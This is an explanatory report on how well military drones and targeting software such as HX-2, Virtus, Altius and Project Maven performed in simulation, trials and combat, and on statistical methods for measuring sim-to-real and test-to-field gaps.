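By September 2026 the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight aircraft, and it plans more through 2027, according to Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. Dstl also had systems from two industry teams tested on representative battlefield tasks. The Army could compare repeated trials like these with simulation if it recorded each aircraft's position and the messages that aircraft received, then simulated the same flights.

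Other projects have moved into live testing. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports flight trials of SwarmMaster, which lets one operator control a group of drones. *Leonardo and Baykar complete first K-SWARM live flight tests in Türkiye* (Singsit, 2026) describes the first phase of a project to coordinate crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In November 2026, the US Army combined coordinated drone strikes with ground robots and missiles in a live-fire demonstration in Germany, according to *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026).

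Success with a few drones is weak evidence that a large swarm will work. If each drone has a 95% chance of launching, all eight drones in a trial will launch 66% of the time. If each drone sends a separate message to every other, the eight send only 56 messages. An eight-drone trial could go well without exposing the launch and radio problems that would stop a swarm of 100.

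## Systems that did worse in the field than in testing

If a strike drone hits its targets on a test range but misses them in combat, the cause may be a bad simulator or a bad catapult. Suppose it hits 95% of its targets in simulation, 85% on a range set up to match the simulation, and 50% in combat. The sim-to-real gap is the 10-point drop from simulation to the range. The 35-point drop from the range to combat is a test-to-field gap, which a perfect simulation of the range wouldn't remove.

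### How to grade a case

The grade depends mainly on whether the two results being compared come from simulation, developmental testing, operational testing or combat. A case shows a sim-to-real gap if it includes a simulated result and a real one for the same system in matching conditions. It shows a test-to-field gap if the system did well in a real test and worse in later, harder use. A single bad result shows neither gap, because the system may never have done any better.

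Figures are more trustworthy when they include the number of attempts and come from someone with no stake in the outcome. Makers have reason to publicise high hit rates, and competitors and unhappy users to pass on low ones. Press stories also tend to repeat one another, so several may rest on a single document.

Operators, maintenance and jamming can cause failures even when the autonomy works, and any weapon normally performs somewhat worse in the field than in testing. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) once found that reliability was two to four times worse in operational tests than in developmental ones, and in some cases over ten times worse. Suppose a vehicle that was never tested in simulation averages 100 hours between failures in developmental testing but 25 in operational testing. Its chance of completing a 20-hour mission without a failure falls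 from 82% to 45%.

### The Air Force's targeting experiment

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program that recognised missiles. It had performed well on data from one sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. Engineers then gave it data from a different sensor, used to find several missiles from almost directly above. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was right about 25% of the time on the new data but reported 90% confidence in its answers.

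This case shows that a shift in data can make a learned system perform worse. Simpson blamed the training data and his account doesn't involve a simulator, so the case doesn't establish a simulator fault. Defense One mentions that researchers increasingly train such software on synthetic images, but it doesn't report that this program did.

The size of the drop is also unknown, because Simpson gave no figure for how well the program did at first. The 90% was its confidence, not its earlier score. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result can't show which change caused the drop. Engineers could separate the effects by changing one at a time, for example by using the original sensor to look at a single missile from above.

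The misplaced confidence is easier to explain. Many classifiers calculate confidence by comparing their scores for the possible labels. With two labels, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is

1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d is the difference between the scores. If "missile" scores 2.2 more than "not a missile", the confidence is 90%. The calculation doesn't register that the network has never seen a missile from above. An operator who asked for only those detections with over 80% confidence would therefore get most of the mistakes too.

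### A mine-hunter tested in familiar waters

The Air Force program failed when the data changed, but the data hardly changed in the US Navy's test of Knifefish, an underwater drone that hunts mines. In May 2019, operators completed 12 missions near the entrance to Boston Harbor, six in each of two areas. The drone records sonar data, which machine-learning software searches for mines after each mission.

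DOT&E judged the test adequate for its stated objectives, but the test areas resembled those where developers had trained and tuned the software, according to Defense Daily. The test also used a limited number of mine types, which developers had also used. DOT&E therefore couldn't say how well Knifefish would detect mines in new waters, recognise other types of mine, or distinguish mines from harmless objects on the seabed.

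Knifefish missed the Navy's reliability target, but hardware failures ended two of its sorties, so the shortfall is weak evidence about the classifier. Even a high score over many missions would have been weak evidence about performance elsewhere, because software that finds 90% of mines on sand may find only 40% on rock.

### Project Maven

Software from the Pentagon's Project Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a DeepLearning.AI article based on Bloomberg's reporting, gives these figures.

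The comparison is between software and people, so it shows neither kind of gap. It also leaves out false alarms. Software that finds 60 of 100 tanks and reports 5 false ones may be more useful for some tasks than an analyst who finds 84 and reports 40 false ones. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Maven's training data emphasised deserts and its success rate dropped in other environments. The Air Force had the same problem, but the article gives no rates for Maven in those other environments.

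Maven's accuracy changed quickly during its first deployment, in 2017. The software labelled people, cars and buildings in video from a small ScanEagle drone over the Middle East. It was right about 60% of the time a few days into the trial and about 80% just over a week in, after several software updates, according to a report reposted by Deep Blue Horizon (2017). Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* credits the 80% figure to Defense One. The updates probably helped, but easier footage could also have raised the score. The drop from this 80% to the 60% in Bloomberg's later report doesn't show that Maven got worse, because the 80% comes from drone video and the 60% from a system that relies largely on satellite images.

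Newer official statements are more positive. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's computer-vision work in 2022, says it has models that meet or exceed human performance in detection, classification and tracking (NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*). If so, the 60% figure is out of date, but the agency's summary gives no newer score.

The newer figures mostly measure speed. In 2025 NGA's director said that 20 people using Maven had matched a 2,000-person targeting cell from 2003, according to Breaking Defense. The Maven Smart System went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models, according to Manson, cited in GZERO Media (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that computer vision is only one part of that system, which also combines many data feeds and manages targets.

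Manson also warned that people were losing the ability to check the results. If checking one target took two minutes, checking 5,000 would take 167 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for about 21 people. The 20-person cell couldn't keep up even if it did nothing else. A modest error rate would therefore matter more than it did at 1,000 targets a day.

### Virtus

Virtus is a loitering munition, a drone that can wait over an area until its operator chooses a target. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces, according to DroneXL (2026). Two of the misses were in Kenya, where its Berlin maker, Stark, brought four drones and launched two. One person said off the record that both missed "considerably" (Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*). One of them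 caught fire on impact after a battery malfunction, according to a report relayed by The Jerusalem Post.

Stark replied that the trials were experimental and that it had successfully flown more than a dozen missions in Kenya (Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*). Both accounts could be true, since a drone can complete a flight without attacking anything. The company also said that Virtus works differently in Ukraine, where a reconnaissance drone assists it.

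By December, General Carsten Breuer, the head of Germany's armed forces, was citing a hit probability above 90% from evaluations at a German training centre. If Virtus had already been that accurate in October, the chance of four independent misses in a row would have been at most one in 10,000. The drone, the crews or the tests had therefore probably changed, unless a shared fault caused several of the misses. Either way, the published results improved over time, the reverse of a test-to-field gap.

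Virtus then passed tests with live warheads in late August 2026, and Helsing's HX-2 passed them in November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). *Loitering Munition*, a statement by the German procurement office, says the drones had to hit set targets reliably and their warheads had to work. Overall qualification was still under way. The office didn't disclose the number of launches or the success rates (UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests*), so outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests were.

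### HX-2

Helsing's HX-2 provides the best evidence of a gap between testing and field performance. The company says it hit close to 100% of its targets in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which relays the German newspaper's investigation, reports that a Ukrainian document given to the German defence ministry recorded five hits in 14 cases. The 95% confidence interval for that hit rate is about 13% to 65%, so if both accounts are accurate, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

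WELT's investigation pointed to unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets, and touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. It found that Russian air defences were mostly not to blame. Of the three faults, only limited target acquisition is clearly a perception problem.

According to a German defence ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025 and seen by Bloomberg, only 25% of the drones could launch in front-line tests (Kyiv Post). Bloomberg's sources blamed the catapult. If the 14 cases include only drones that launched, and the same rates held across both sets of tests, then about 9% of the drones brought to the front hit a target. Eliminating launch failures would raise that to 36%, compared with 25% for perfect targeting. A maker and a user could therefore quote very different success rates for the same tests, depending on whether they count failed launches.

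The drones at the front may also have differed from the design. According to The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*, some lacked AI components for navigation, finding targets and guiding the final approach. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's military rejects German Helsing drones over critical flaw* cites three Bloomberg sources who said jamming repeatedly cut the links to operators. Software for the final approach could help a drone finish its attack after losing the link, so a drone without that software would suffer more from the same jamming. Testers would need to know which components each drone carried before blaming its autonomy.

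Helsing called the presentation an unverified internal document. It also said the unit that tested the HX-2 had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones, which would suggest that the unit did not consider the weapon useless.

Later accounts are mixed. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a mission that its reporters joined. The crew had picked a day with good weather. The drone's motor failed to start on the first attempt, but the drone launched on the second. Clouds then caused navigation trouble, and the crew aborted the mission. The crew hit a truck on its next deployment and credited better weather. The unit's senior sergeant said that Helsing's earlier HF-1 had also done poorly at first, but after improvements had hit more than half of its targets in the area.

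Soldiers in a Ukrainian state-media video said about 80% of launched HX-2 drones hit their targets, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. Rozouvan's *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (October 2026) reported rising demand from Ukrainian units. The drone may well have improved, but the 80% figure comes without the number of launches.

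Even the number of HX-2 combat flights is uncertain. Channel 24's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг* cites the defence publisher Janes for the claim that the drones have flown thousands of combat sorties since October 2025, but warns that this is hard to verify. In July 2026, DW quoted Helsing as saying that the drones had "not flown in sufficient numbers at the front" for a fundamental assessment. A thousand recorded sorties would be enough to estimate a hit rate to within about 3 percentage points. Either most of the sorties came later, or one of the claims is misleading.

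### Altius

The evidence on Anduril's Altius drone consists mainly of individual failures, with no overall success rate. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Ukraine's security service stopped using the drones in 2024 after they lost communication and missed targets. Anduril says its drones have hit a significant number of Russian targets.

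In November 2025 two Altius drones crashed in separate US Air Force tests in Florida. One fell 8,000 feet after a plane released it, and the other spiralled to the ground (OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*). These tests came after the drone's combat failures, so they can't serve as the earlier test results to compare with combat. The crashes suggest that jamming wasn't the drone's only problem, although the Air Force may have been testing a different version.

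The British defence ministry says Ukraine's navy is satisfied with its Altius drones, and Britain agreed in March 2025 to send it more (DroneXL, 2025). Drones may meet less jamming over the Black Sea than over the front line, so the navy's and the security service's differing assessments could both be right.

### The grades

| Case | What the evidence compares | Grade | Main alternative explanations |
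|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force program | Data from two sensors | Neither gap; a shift in data | Sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed |
| Knifefish | No second result; one test in familiar waters | Neither gap; the test was unlikely to reveal one | Hardware faults reduced reliability |
| Maven | Software and human analysts | Neither gap | Training data mostly from deserts |
| Virtus | Early trials and later tests | Neither gap; results improved | Immature design, battery fault |
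| HX-2 | Maker's account of trials and front-line tests | Test-to-field gap, size uncertain | Catapult, jamming, controls, missing components |
| Altius | Combat reports and later crashes | Neither gap | Jamming, different versions |

None of the six cases shows a sim-to-real gap, because none includes a simulated result, and the same is true of the Navy's drone boats and the jammed shells in Ukraine. The makers may have simulated their drones extensively, and the simulations may have been badly wrong, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the predictions.

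A poor result shows a sim-to-real gap only if the system did better in earlier testing. In one Air Force trial, software produced a plan of attack in 10 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a person, but some of its plans called for infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*). The software had no earlier, better result, so the trial doesn't show a gap.

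### Leaks, advertisements and secret data

The published cases aren't a fair sample. Failures tend to become public through leaked documents and unnamed officials, while companies announce successes themselves. Suppose each shot from a drone has a 60% chance of hitting its target, and the drone takes part in 20 trials of five shots each. There is an 80% chance that at least one trial produces five hits, which the company can advertise. There is also an 84% chance that at least one trial produces one hit or none, which someone can leak. Readers would then see a drone that works perfectly in one place and hardly at all in another, even though its accuracy never changed.

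Field results also depend on when crews choose to use a system. The HX-2 crew waited for clear weather, which should raise the drone's hit rate. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". If crews use it mainly in those conditions, its combat record could look better than its results in a test against hidden targets.

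Complaints about failures in the field may not reach the people who could correct the tests. Ivan Kaunov, a Ukrainian drone pilot who now develops drones, told The Kyiv Independent that when he reported navigation failures under jamming, one Western manufacturer advised him to tighten the antenna. If a company treats such reports as user error, its drones will keep passing tests that lack realistic jamming.

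Independent government testers could correct much of this selection by publishing good and bad results together. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) already calls for rigorous statistical comparisons of simulation predictions with physical test results, which the cases above lack. DOT&E also wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. This could expose problems earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. But if testers merge the results, it will be harder to see whether a system got worse when ordinary soldiers took over from engineers.

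DOT&E's access to programmes and data is also limited. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out that one fast-track route for buying weapons falls outside DOT&E's formal mandate. It also asked whether DOT&E needs its own repository for test data, since it relies on a contractor-managed system (Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). An autonomous weapon bought through the fast-track route could therefore reach troops without an independent report comparing its operational results with earlier tests.

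## Measuring and bounding the gap with paired tests

Paired tests could supply the missing comparison with simulation for drones such as the HX-2 and Altius. Each test yields a discrepancy, the real outcome minus the simulated one.

### How to run a paired test

For a small drone that has to find a truck and follow it, testers could proceed as follows:

1. Before flying, choose the outcome, such as whether the drone finds the truck within ten minutes. Testers who choose afterwards can pick whichever measure makes the simulator look best.
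2. During the flight, record every condition the simulator needs as an input, including the weather, the truck's route, how long its engine has run, and the version of the drone's software.
3. Rerun the flight in simulation with those conditions and the same software.
4. Compare the outcomes, then the trajectories.
5. If they differ, replace one simulated part at a time with recorded or exact data, and see which replacement removes the difference.

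Comparing trajectories can reveal errors that comparing outcomes would miss. The simulated drone might fly straight to the truck while the real one overshoots twice, and both would count as successes. The Fréchet distance is a common measure of how much two paths differ. If two people joined by a rope each walked along one of the paths without turning back, the Fréchet distance would be the length of the shortest rope that let them both finish.

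Even a perfect simulator will sometimes disagree with a live result. If the drone has an 80% chance of success in certain conditions, one real flight and one perfect simulation will end differently 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Averaging many simulated runs of each case removes the simulator's share of this noise, which halves the variance of the discrepancy in this example.

Testers also have to keep data from the paired flights out of the simulator's calibration. Otherwise the agreement between simulation and flight will look too good, as it did at Keweenaw after developers corrected their vehicle models.

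### Fifty pairs, worked through

Suppose testers draw 10,000 sets of conditions at random from the missions they expect, and the drone succeeds in 92% of the simulations. They then draw 50 more sets, fly them for real and simulate each one. The simulation succeeds 46 times and the real drone 38 times. The average discrepancy is −16 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is

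92% + (38 − 46)/50 = 76%

The precision of this estimate depends on which pairs disagree, and the same totals can arise in different ways:

| | Pairs disagree 8 to 0 | Pairs disagree 10 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 38 | 36 |
| Only the simulation succeeds | 8 | 10 |
| Only the real drone succeeds | 0 | 2 |
| Both fail | 4 | 2 |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate | 5.2 points | 6.6 points |
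| Standard error from the live flights alone | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |

The standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(s_D²/n + s_S²/N)

where s_D² is the variance of the discrepancy over the n pairs and s_S² is the variance of the outcome over the N other simulations. For pass-or-fail results, s_D² is the share of pairs that disagree minus the square of the average discrepancy. That gives 0.16 − 0.16² = 0.134 when the pairs disagree 8 to 0, and 0.24 − 0.16² = 0.214 when they disagree 10 to 2. The live flights alone have a variance of 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182. The simulation therefore helps in the first case and makes the estimate worse in the second, even though its overall success rate is the same in both.

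The 50 pairs give about the same precision as 68 live flights in the first case and 42 in the second. Running a million simulations instead of 10,000 would hardly change these figures, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the pairs.

The corrected estimate here equals the plain live success rate, 38 out of 50, only because the 50 flights happened to be typical, with the simulator succeeding in 92% of them too. If testers had drawn harder conditions by chance, the simulation might have succeeded 43 times and the real drone 35 times. The live rate would then be 70%, but the corrected estimate would still be 76%, because the correction accounts for the harder conditions.

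### Deciding how much weight to give the simulator

This correction is an example of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a few real measurements to correct a large number of predictions. Its original version could do worse than the real measurements alone, as it does when the pairs disagree 10 to 2. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight λ. For a success rate, the estimate becomes

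live rate + λ × (simulated rate over the N runs − simulated rate over the n pairs)

With λ at 1, this is the full correction, and with λ at 0 it ignores the simulator. *FAB-PPI* (2025) gives the formula for the best weight:

λ = c / ((1 + n/N) v)

where c is the covariance between the live and simulated outcomes and v is the variance of the simulated ones. In the example, λ is 0.82 when the pairs disagree 8 to 0, and the standard error falls slightly, to 5.1 points. When they disagree 10 to 2, λ is 0.28 and the standard error is 5.9. The simulator now does no harm, but 10,000 runs have improved on the live data by only about a tenth of a point.

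These results assume that testers drew the live and simulated conditions independently from the same distribution. The usual confidence intervals also assume enough pairs for averages to follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when only eight or twelve pairs disagree.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues avoided the bell-curve assumption in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) by using intervals that are valid for small samples. They tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. To reduce noise in the pairs, they averaged 20 simulations around each real starting position.

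With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for one policy narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method reduced the number of live trials needed by over a quarter. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over a fifth. But when the team excluded the hardest of that policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations stopped helping. The simulator had correctly predicted that the excluded position was harder, but not which objects the arm would drop in the other three.

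The same thing could happen with the drone. If a simulator reproduces only the fact that night is harder than day, its results would correlate with real results in a test that covers both, but not in a test flown entirely at night. Testers therefore need to check the correlation again whenever they narrow the range of conditions.

The robot-arm experiment also shows how hard it is to meet the method's assumptions. The extra simulated objects came from an online collection, not from the same source as the real ones, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that the two sets are alike. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) has since adopted the method for detailed tests of robot manipulation.

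### Correlation and ranking

Published studies often report a different correlation, calculated across policies instead of across cases. The study of robots that slid along walls, for example, compared the simulated and real success rates of nine policies. A high correlation across policies suggests that a simulator can help developers choose a policy, provided the new policies resemble the ones already tested. It doesn't show that the simulator can predict which flights will fail, or even that its success rates are roughly right.

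Rank metrics don't measure the size of the differences between scores. Kendall's τ takes every pair of policies and subtracts the share that the simulator puts in the wrong order from the share it puts in the right order. Suppose three versions of the drone's software succeed in 70%, 71% and 90% of live flights, and in 81%, 80% and 95% of simulated ones. The simulator orders two of the three pairs correctly, so τ is only 0.33, even though choosing the first version over the second would lower the live success rate by just 1 percentage point. If the first version succeeded in only 50% of live flights, τ would still be 0.33, but the same choice would lower the rate by 21 points. It is more useful to report how much a wrong ranking would reduce live performance.

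### A discrepancy that changes with the conditions

An average discrepancy of −16 points could mean −5 in clear air and −60 in haze. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a model that lets the discrepancy vary:

y(x) = ρ η(x, θ) + δ(x) + e

Here, y is the live outcome in conditions x, η is the simulator's prediction, θ is the group of settings that nobody knows exactly, δ is the discrepancy, and e is random measurement error. The factor ρ rescales the prediction, and many users set it to 1. Analysts usually model δ as a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions have similar discrepancies.

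Suppose a thermal camera finds a truck at a certain distance, and before any flights testers expect the simulated distance to be off by about 500 metres either way. In one precise paired test at 20 °C, the real distance is 300 metres shorter than the simulated one. If the link between discrepancies weakens over roughly 10 degrees (a correlation of exp(−h²/200) for temperatures h degrees apart), the model predicts:

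| Air temperature | Expected discrepancy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | −300 m | 0 m |
| 25 °C | −265 m | 235 m |
| 40 °C | −41 m | 495 m |

The expected discrepancy at 40 °C is small only because the model has almost no information there and defaults to its starting assumption of zero. A tester who read only the middle column would wrongly conclude that the simulator is most accurate at 40 °C, where no tests were run.

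The smoothness assumption can also fail. Around thermal crossover, the discrepancy may change completely within an hour, and a model fitted to tests at noon and midnight would miss that change.

The data also often can't separate θ from δ. If the real truck looks colder than the simulated one, the simulator may have the wrong emissivity for the paint (θ) or the wrong equation for how the truck cools (δ). Either explanation can fit the flights so far, but they predict different errors under low cloud, where emissivity hardly matters. Measuring the paint in a laboratory would distinguish between them better than more flights in clear weather.

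### Bounding the simulator's error

A commander may care more about the largest possible error than the average error. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022), a study partly funded by a US Air Force test and evaluation programme, describes a simple way to bound the error. Testers start the real system and the simulator in the same state, give both the same command, and measure how far apart they are one time step later. They repeat this for N randomly drawn states and commands, and take the largest difference as the bound.

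The bound then covers at least a share 1 − ε of all further draws, with a confidence of

1 − (1 − ε)^N

For example, the largest of 59 draws is a bound that covers at least 95% of further draws, with 95% confidence. If more than 5% of draws exceeded some value, the chance of 59 in a row staying below it would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The bound holds for any error distribution, provided the draws are independent and the distribution stays fixed.

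Akella and colleagues tried this on small wheeled robots and a four-legged one. For the wheeled robots, 600 draws gave a bound that covered at least 99.5% of steps, and 1,800 further draws were consistent with it. The team then added random errors, no larger than the bound, to a very simple simulator, chose controllers that succeeded in it at least 99% of the time, and ran them on the real robots. All 40 runs on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one succeeded. Those runs alone establish, with 95% confidence, only that the success rates are at least about 93% and 74%.

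The guarantee is also weak because it covers only a single step. If each step has a 99.5% chance of staying within the bound, and steps are independent, a run of 200 steps has only a 37% chance of staying within it throughout. The added errors also pointed in random directions, so they partly cancelled out, whereas a real disturbance such as a steady crosswind pushes the same way at every step. Testers can avoid the single-step limit by treating a whole flight as one draw and bounding its largest error, but each draw then requires a full flight.

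A single bound for all conditions must also be large enough for the worst ones. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a bound that varies with the system's state and command, so a controller can be conservative only where the model is inaccurate. But it bounds the difference between a simple mathematical model and a more detailed simulator, so the difference between that simulator and real hardware is unmeasured.

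### Fifty-nine clean trials

The same arithmetic works without a simulator. If a system completes 59 trials without a failure, testers can claim at least 95% reliability with 95% confidence. For 99% reliability, they need 299 trials without a failure. One failure in 93 trials also supports the 95% claim, but testers should decide before starting how many failures they will accept.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, their conditions represent the real missions, and the system stays the same. Fifty-nine flights on one calm afternoon share the same weather, so they provide little evidence about other days. If engineers change the software after flight 40, the first 40 flights no longer count fully towards the total, unless they can show that the change doesn't affect the behaviour under test.

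### Where to place scarce live points

Random flights are an inefficient way to find a simulator's mistakes, because many take place in conditions where any reasonable simulator would be right. Suppose a simulated drone can detect a truck up to 3 km away, but the real one can detect it only up to 2.2 km. Both succeed at 1 km and fail at 4 km, so only flights between 2.2 and 3 km reveal the error. Testers will find it sooner if they fly near the distance at which the simulator predicts detection will fail. If results were perfectly repeatable, they could locate the real limit to within 250 metres in four flights by repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and 4 km.

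Testers can also run real flights under the conditions where simulators disagree, since at least one simulator must be wrong there. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who reviewed 235 driving studies, note that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system. Choosing flights this way works only if the simulators differ in something that matters, as with the altered simulators that exposed fragile swarm designs.

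Testers can use a discrepancy model such as Kennedy and O'Hagan's to choose other conditions to test. In the thermal camera example, they would learn far more from a flight at 40 °C than from a second flight at 20 °C. They should weigh the model's uncertainty about a condition alongside how often that condition occurs and how much damage a failure would do. Large uncertainty about performance in snow matters little to a force deploying to a desert.

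Targeted flights don't have the same mix of conditions as the missions, so testers can't just average the results. Suppose haze occurs on 20% of missions, but testers fly half of their 50 flights in haze because they distrust the simulator there. The drone succeeds in 22 of 25 flights in clear air and 10 of 25 in haze. The plain average is 64%, but weighting each success rate by how often that weather occurs on missions gives 78%. Badithela and colleagues drew their live tests at random and left targeted sampling for future work.

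Akella's bound and the 59-trial rule also require random draws. With 80 flights, testers could draw 59 at random and use the other 21 to look for failures.

### Tracing a failure by swapping parts

Engineers can't tell from an overall discrepancy what to repair. Only 61 of the 235 driving studies in the review report more than one family of measurements, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour. Even in those studies, the measurements don't prove that an error in one family caused a failure in another.

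Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for causes by running the same courses in four set-ups with a small indoor car:

- In full simulation, the car, its sensors and the track were all virtual.
- In the second set-up, the real car drove, but its software received simulated sensor data.
- In mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with simulated objects inserted.
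- In the real tests, everything was physical.

They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other used lidar to locate obstacles and then planned a path. Neither failed in any set-up on the easiest course. The failures elsewhere were:

| System and course | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
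| Camera, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

For the camera system, the simulator predicted failures on one course that did not happen in reality, and missed real failures on the other. It was wrong in all eight tests, but pooling the courses gives five failures in simulation and three in reality, which looks like only a moderate gap.

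The trajectories suggest that the sensors caused the gap. On the harder course, the camera system's simulated path differed from the real one by a Fréchet distance of 3.25 metres. Using the real car with simulated sensors did not reduce the difference (3.55 metres), but using real sensor data reduced it to 0.30 metres.

For the lidar system, the team also gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The failures disappeared in the real tests as well as in simulation, and the difference between the paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. This is strong evidence that late or missed detections caused the real crashes and that the simulated lidar had hidden the problem. The simulated car also turned left in a circle 45% too tight, but this steering error had little effect on the result, probably because the car's software kept correcting its course.

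Some of the comparisons rest on very few runs. If the true failure rates were equal, a difference as large as four failures in eight runs versus none in eight would still occur by chance about 8% of the time, and the difference between two in eight and four in eight could easily be chance. The results for the camera system are much clearer. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that their simulator's images were not fully realistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. They suggest finding possible failures in simulation and replaying them with a real vehicle, which would suit a military range where real obstacles or opponents are expensive.

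### West Point's paired roll-outs

Sometimes engineers don't know which part to swap, because the simulator lacks something nobody thought of. At the US Military Academy at West Point, Lyons, Finocchiaro and colleagues (2020) tested a way to find such omissions in *A Monte Carlo Approach to Closing the Reality Gap*. Their 3.5 kg robot truck had to pass three GPS waypoints in a field within 39 seconds. The simulated field was flat, but the team put a steep ramp between two of the waypoints in the real one.

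The team recorded the truck's sensor readings and commands in both settings, then calculated how often each situation led to each next one. They used these records to generate 100 paired roll-outs. Each roll-out started both versions in the same situation and followed the recorded transitions until the two diverged. This required no further driving because the roll-outs only recombined existing data.

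They found 15 distinct points of divergence, many clustered around and just after the waypoint before the ramp. The software then altered the simulated truck's position, direction and pitch near those points to match what had happened outdoors. In the corrected simulation, the truck did much worse than before, but not as badly as in the field. Engineers then added a rule that made the truck drive harder when it pitched upwards, which helped both in the corrected simulation and on the real ramp.

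The method found where the simulator was wrong without any information about the ramp. But the team had created the fault themselves, and a steep ramp is easy to detect. Most recorded situations had only one observed next state, so the method had little data for telling a real difference from an unusual run. The corrections also apply only near where the truck drove. The corrected simulator would be wrong again if the same ramp were on the other side of the field, although the engineers' new rule would still work there.

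### An interceptor and its virtual target

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes an aircraft that uses a camera to chase other drones. A neural network trained in simulation controls its throttle and control surfaces directly. In early flights the team couldn't tell whether an interception had failed because of the network's flying or because the detector had lost the target.

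They separated the two with a virtual target. Software calculated where a 1.7-metre-wide drone at a given set of coordinates would appear to the interceptor's camera, then sent the network's tracking filter the box a detector would have drawn around it. The interceptor, wind and flight controls were real, but the detector could no longer miss the target or mistake something else for it.

| Target | Attempts | Reported interceptions | Other results |
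|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | Turned away once |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 | Two near misses, two aborted after steering away |
| Real drone | 6 | 3 | One attempt chased a bird or another aircraft |

The detector can't have caused the failures against virtual targets. The team thinks the tracking filter probably produced absurd distance estimates in the two aborted attempts, so the aircraft may have flown correctly towards a wrong position. But the chase after the wrong object was clearly a perception failure. The simulator modelled missed detections but not false ones, so it could not have predicted this failure.

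The equal success rates against moving virtual targets and the real drone don't mean that perception made no difference. A virtual interception required the aircraft to come within 3 metres. With the real drone, the pilots took over to prevent a collision, and the team used video frames to estimate distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. The aircraft probably came closer than estimated in the last two attempts, but nobody can check because the target's flight log became corrupted 17 seconds after launch.

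The evidence is also too limited to show how well the simulator predicted these flights. Simulated success ranged from 47% to 83% depending on the angle of approach, while four successes in eight live attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The team didn't rerun each flight in simulation, although this is unusually easy with virtual targets, whose paths are known exactly. After the flights, the team found a bug that had made turning about twice as hard in the training simulator as in reality. Comparing real and simulated turns would probably have exposed it sooner.

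### Taking a bound to another theatre

A bound measured on one test range depends on that range's mix of conditions. Suppose a drone never fails in clear air but fails 40% of the time in haze, and the range has haze on 10% of days. Its true reliability there is 96%, so a claim of at least 95%, based on 59 trials without a failure, would be correct. If the same drone with the same software deploys somewhere with haze on 60% of days, its reliability drops to 76%.

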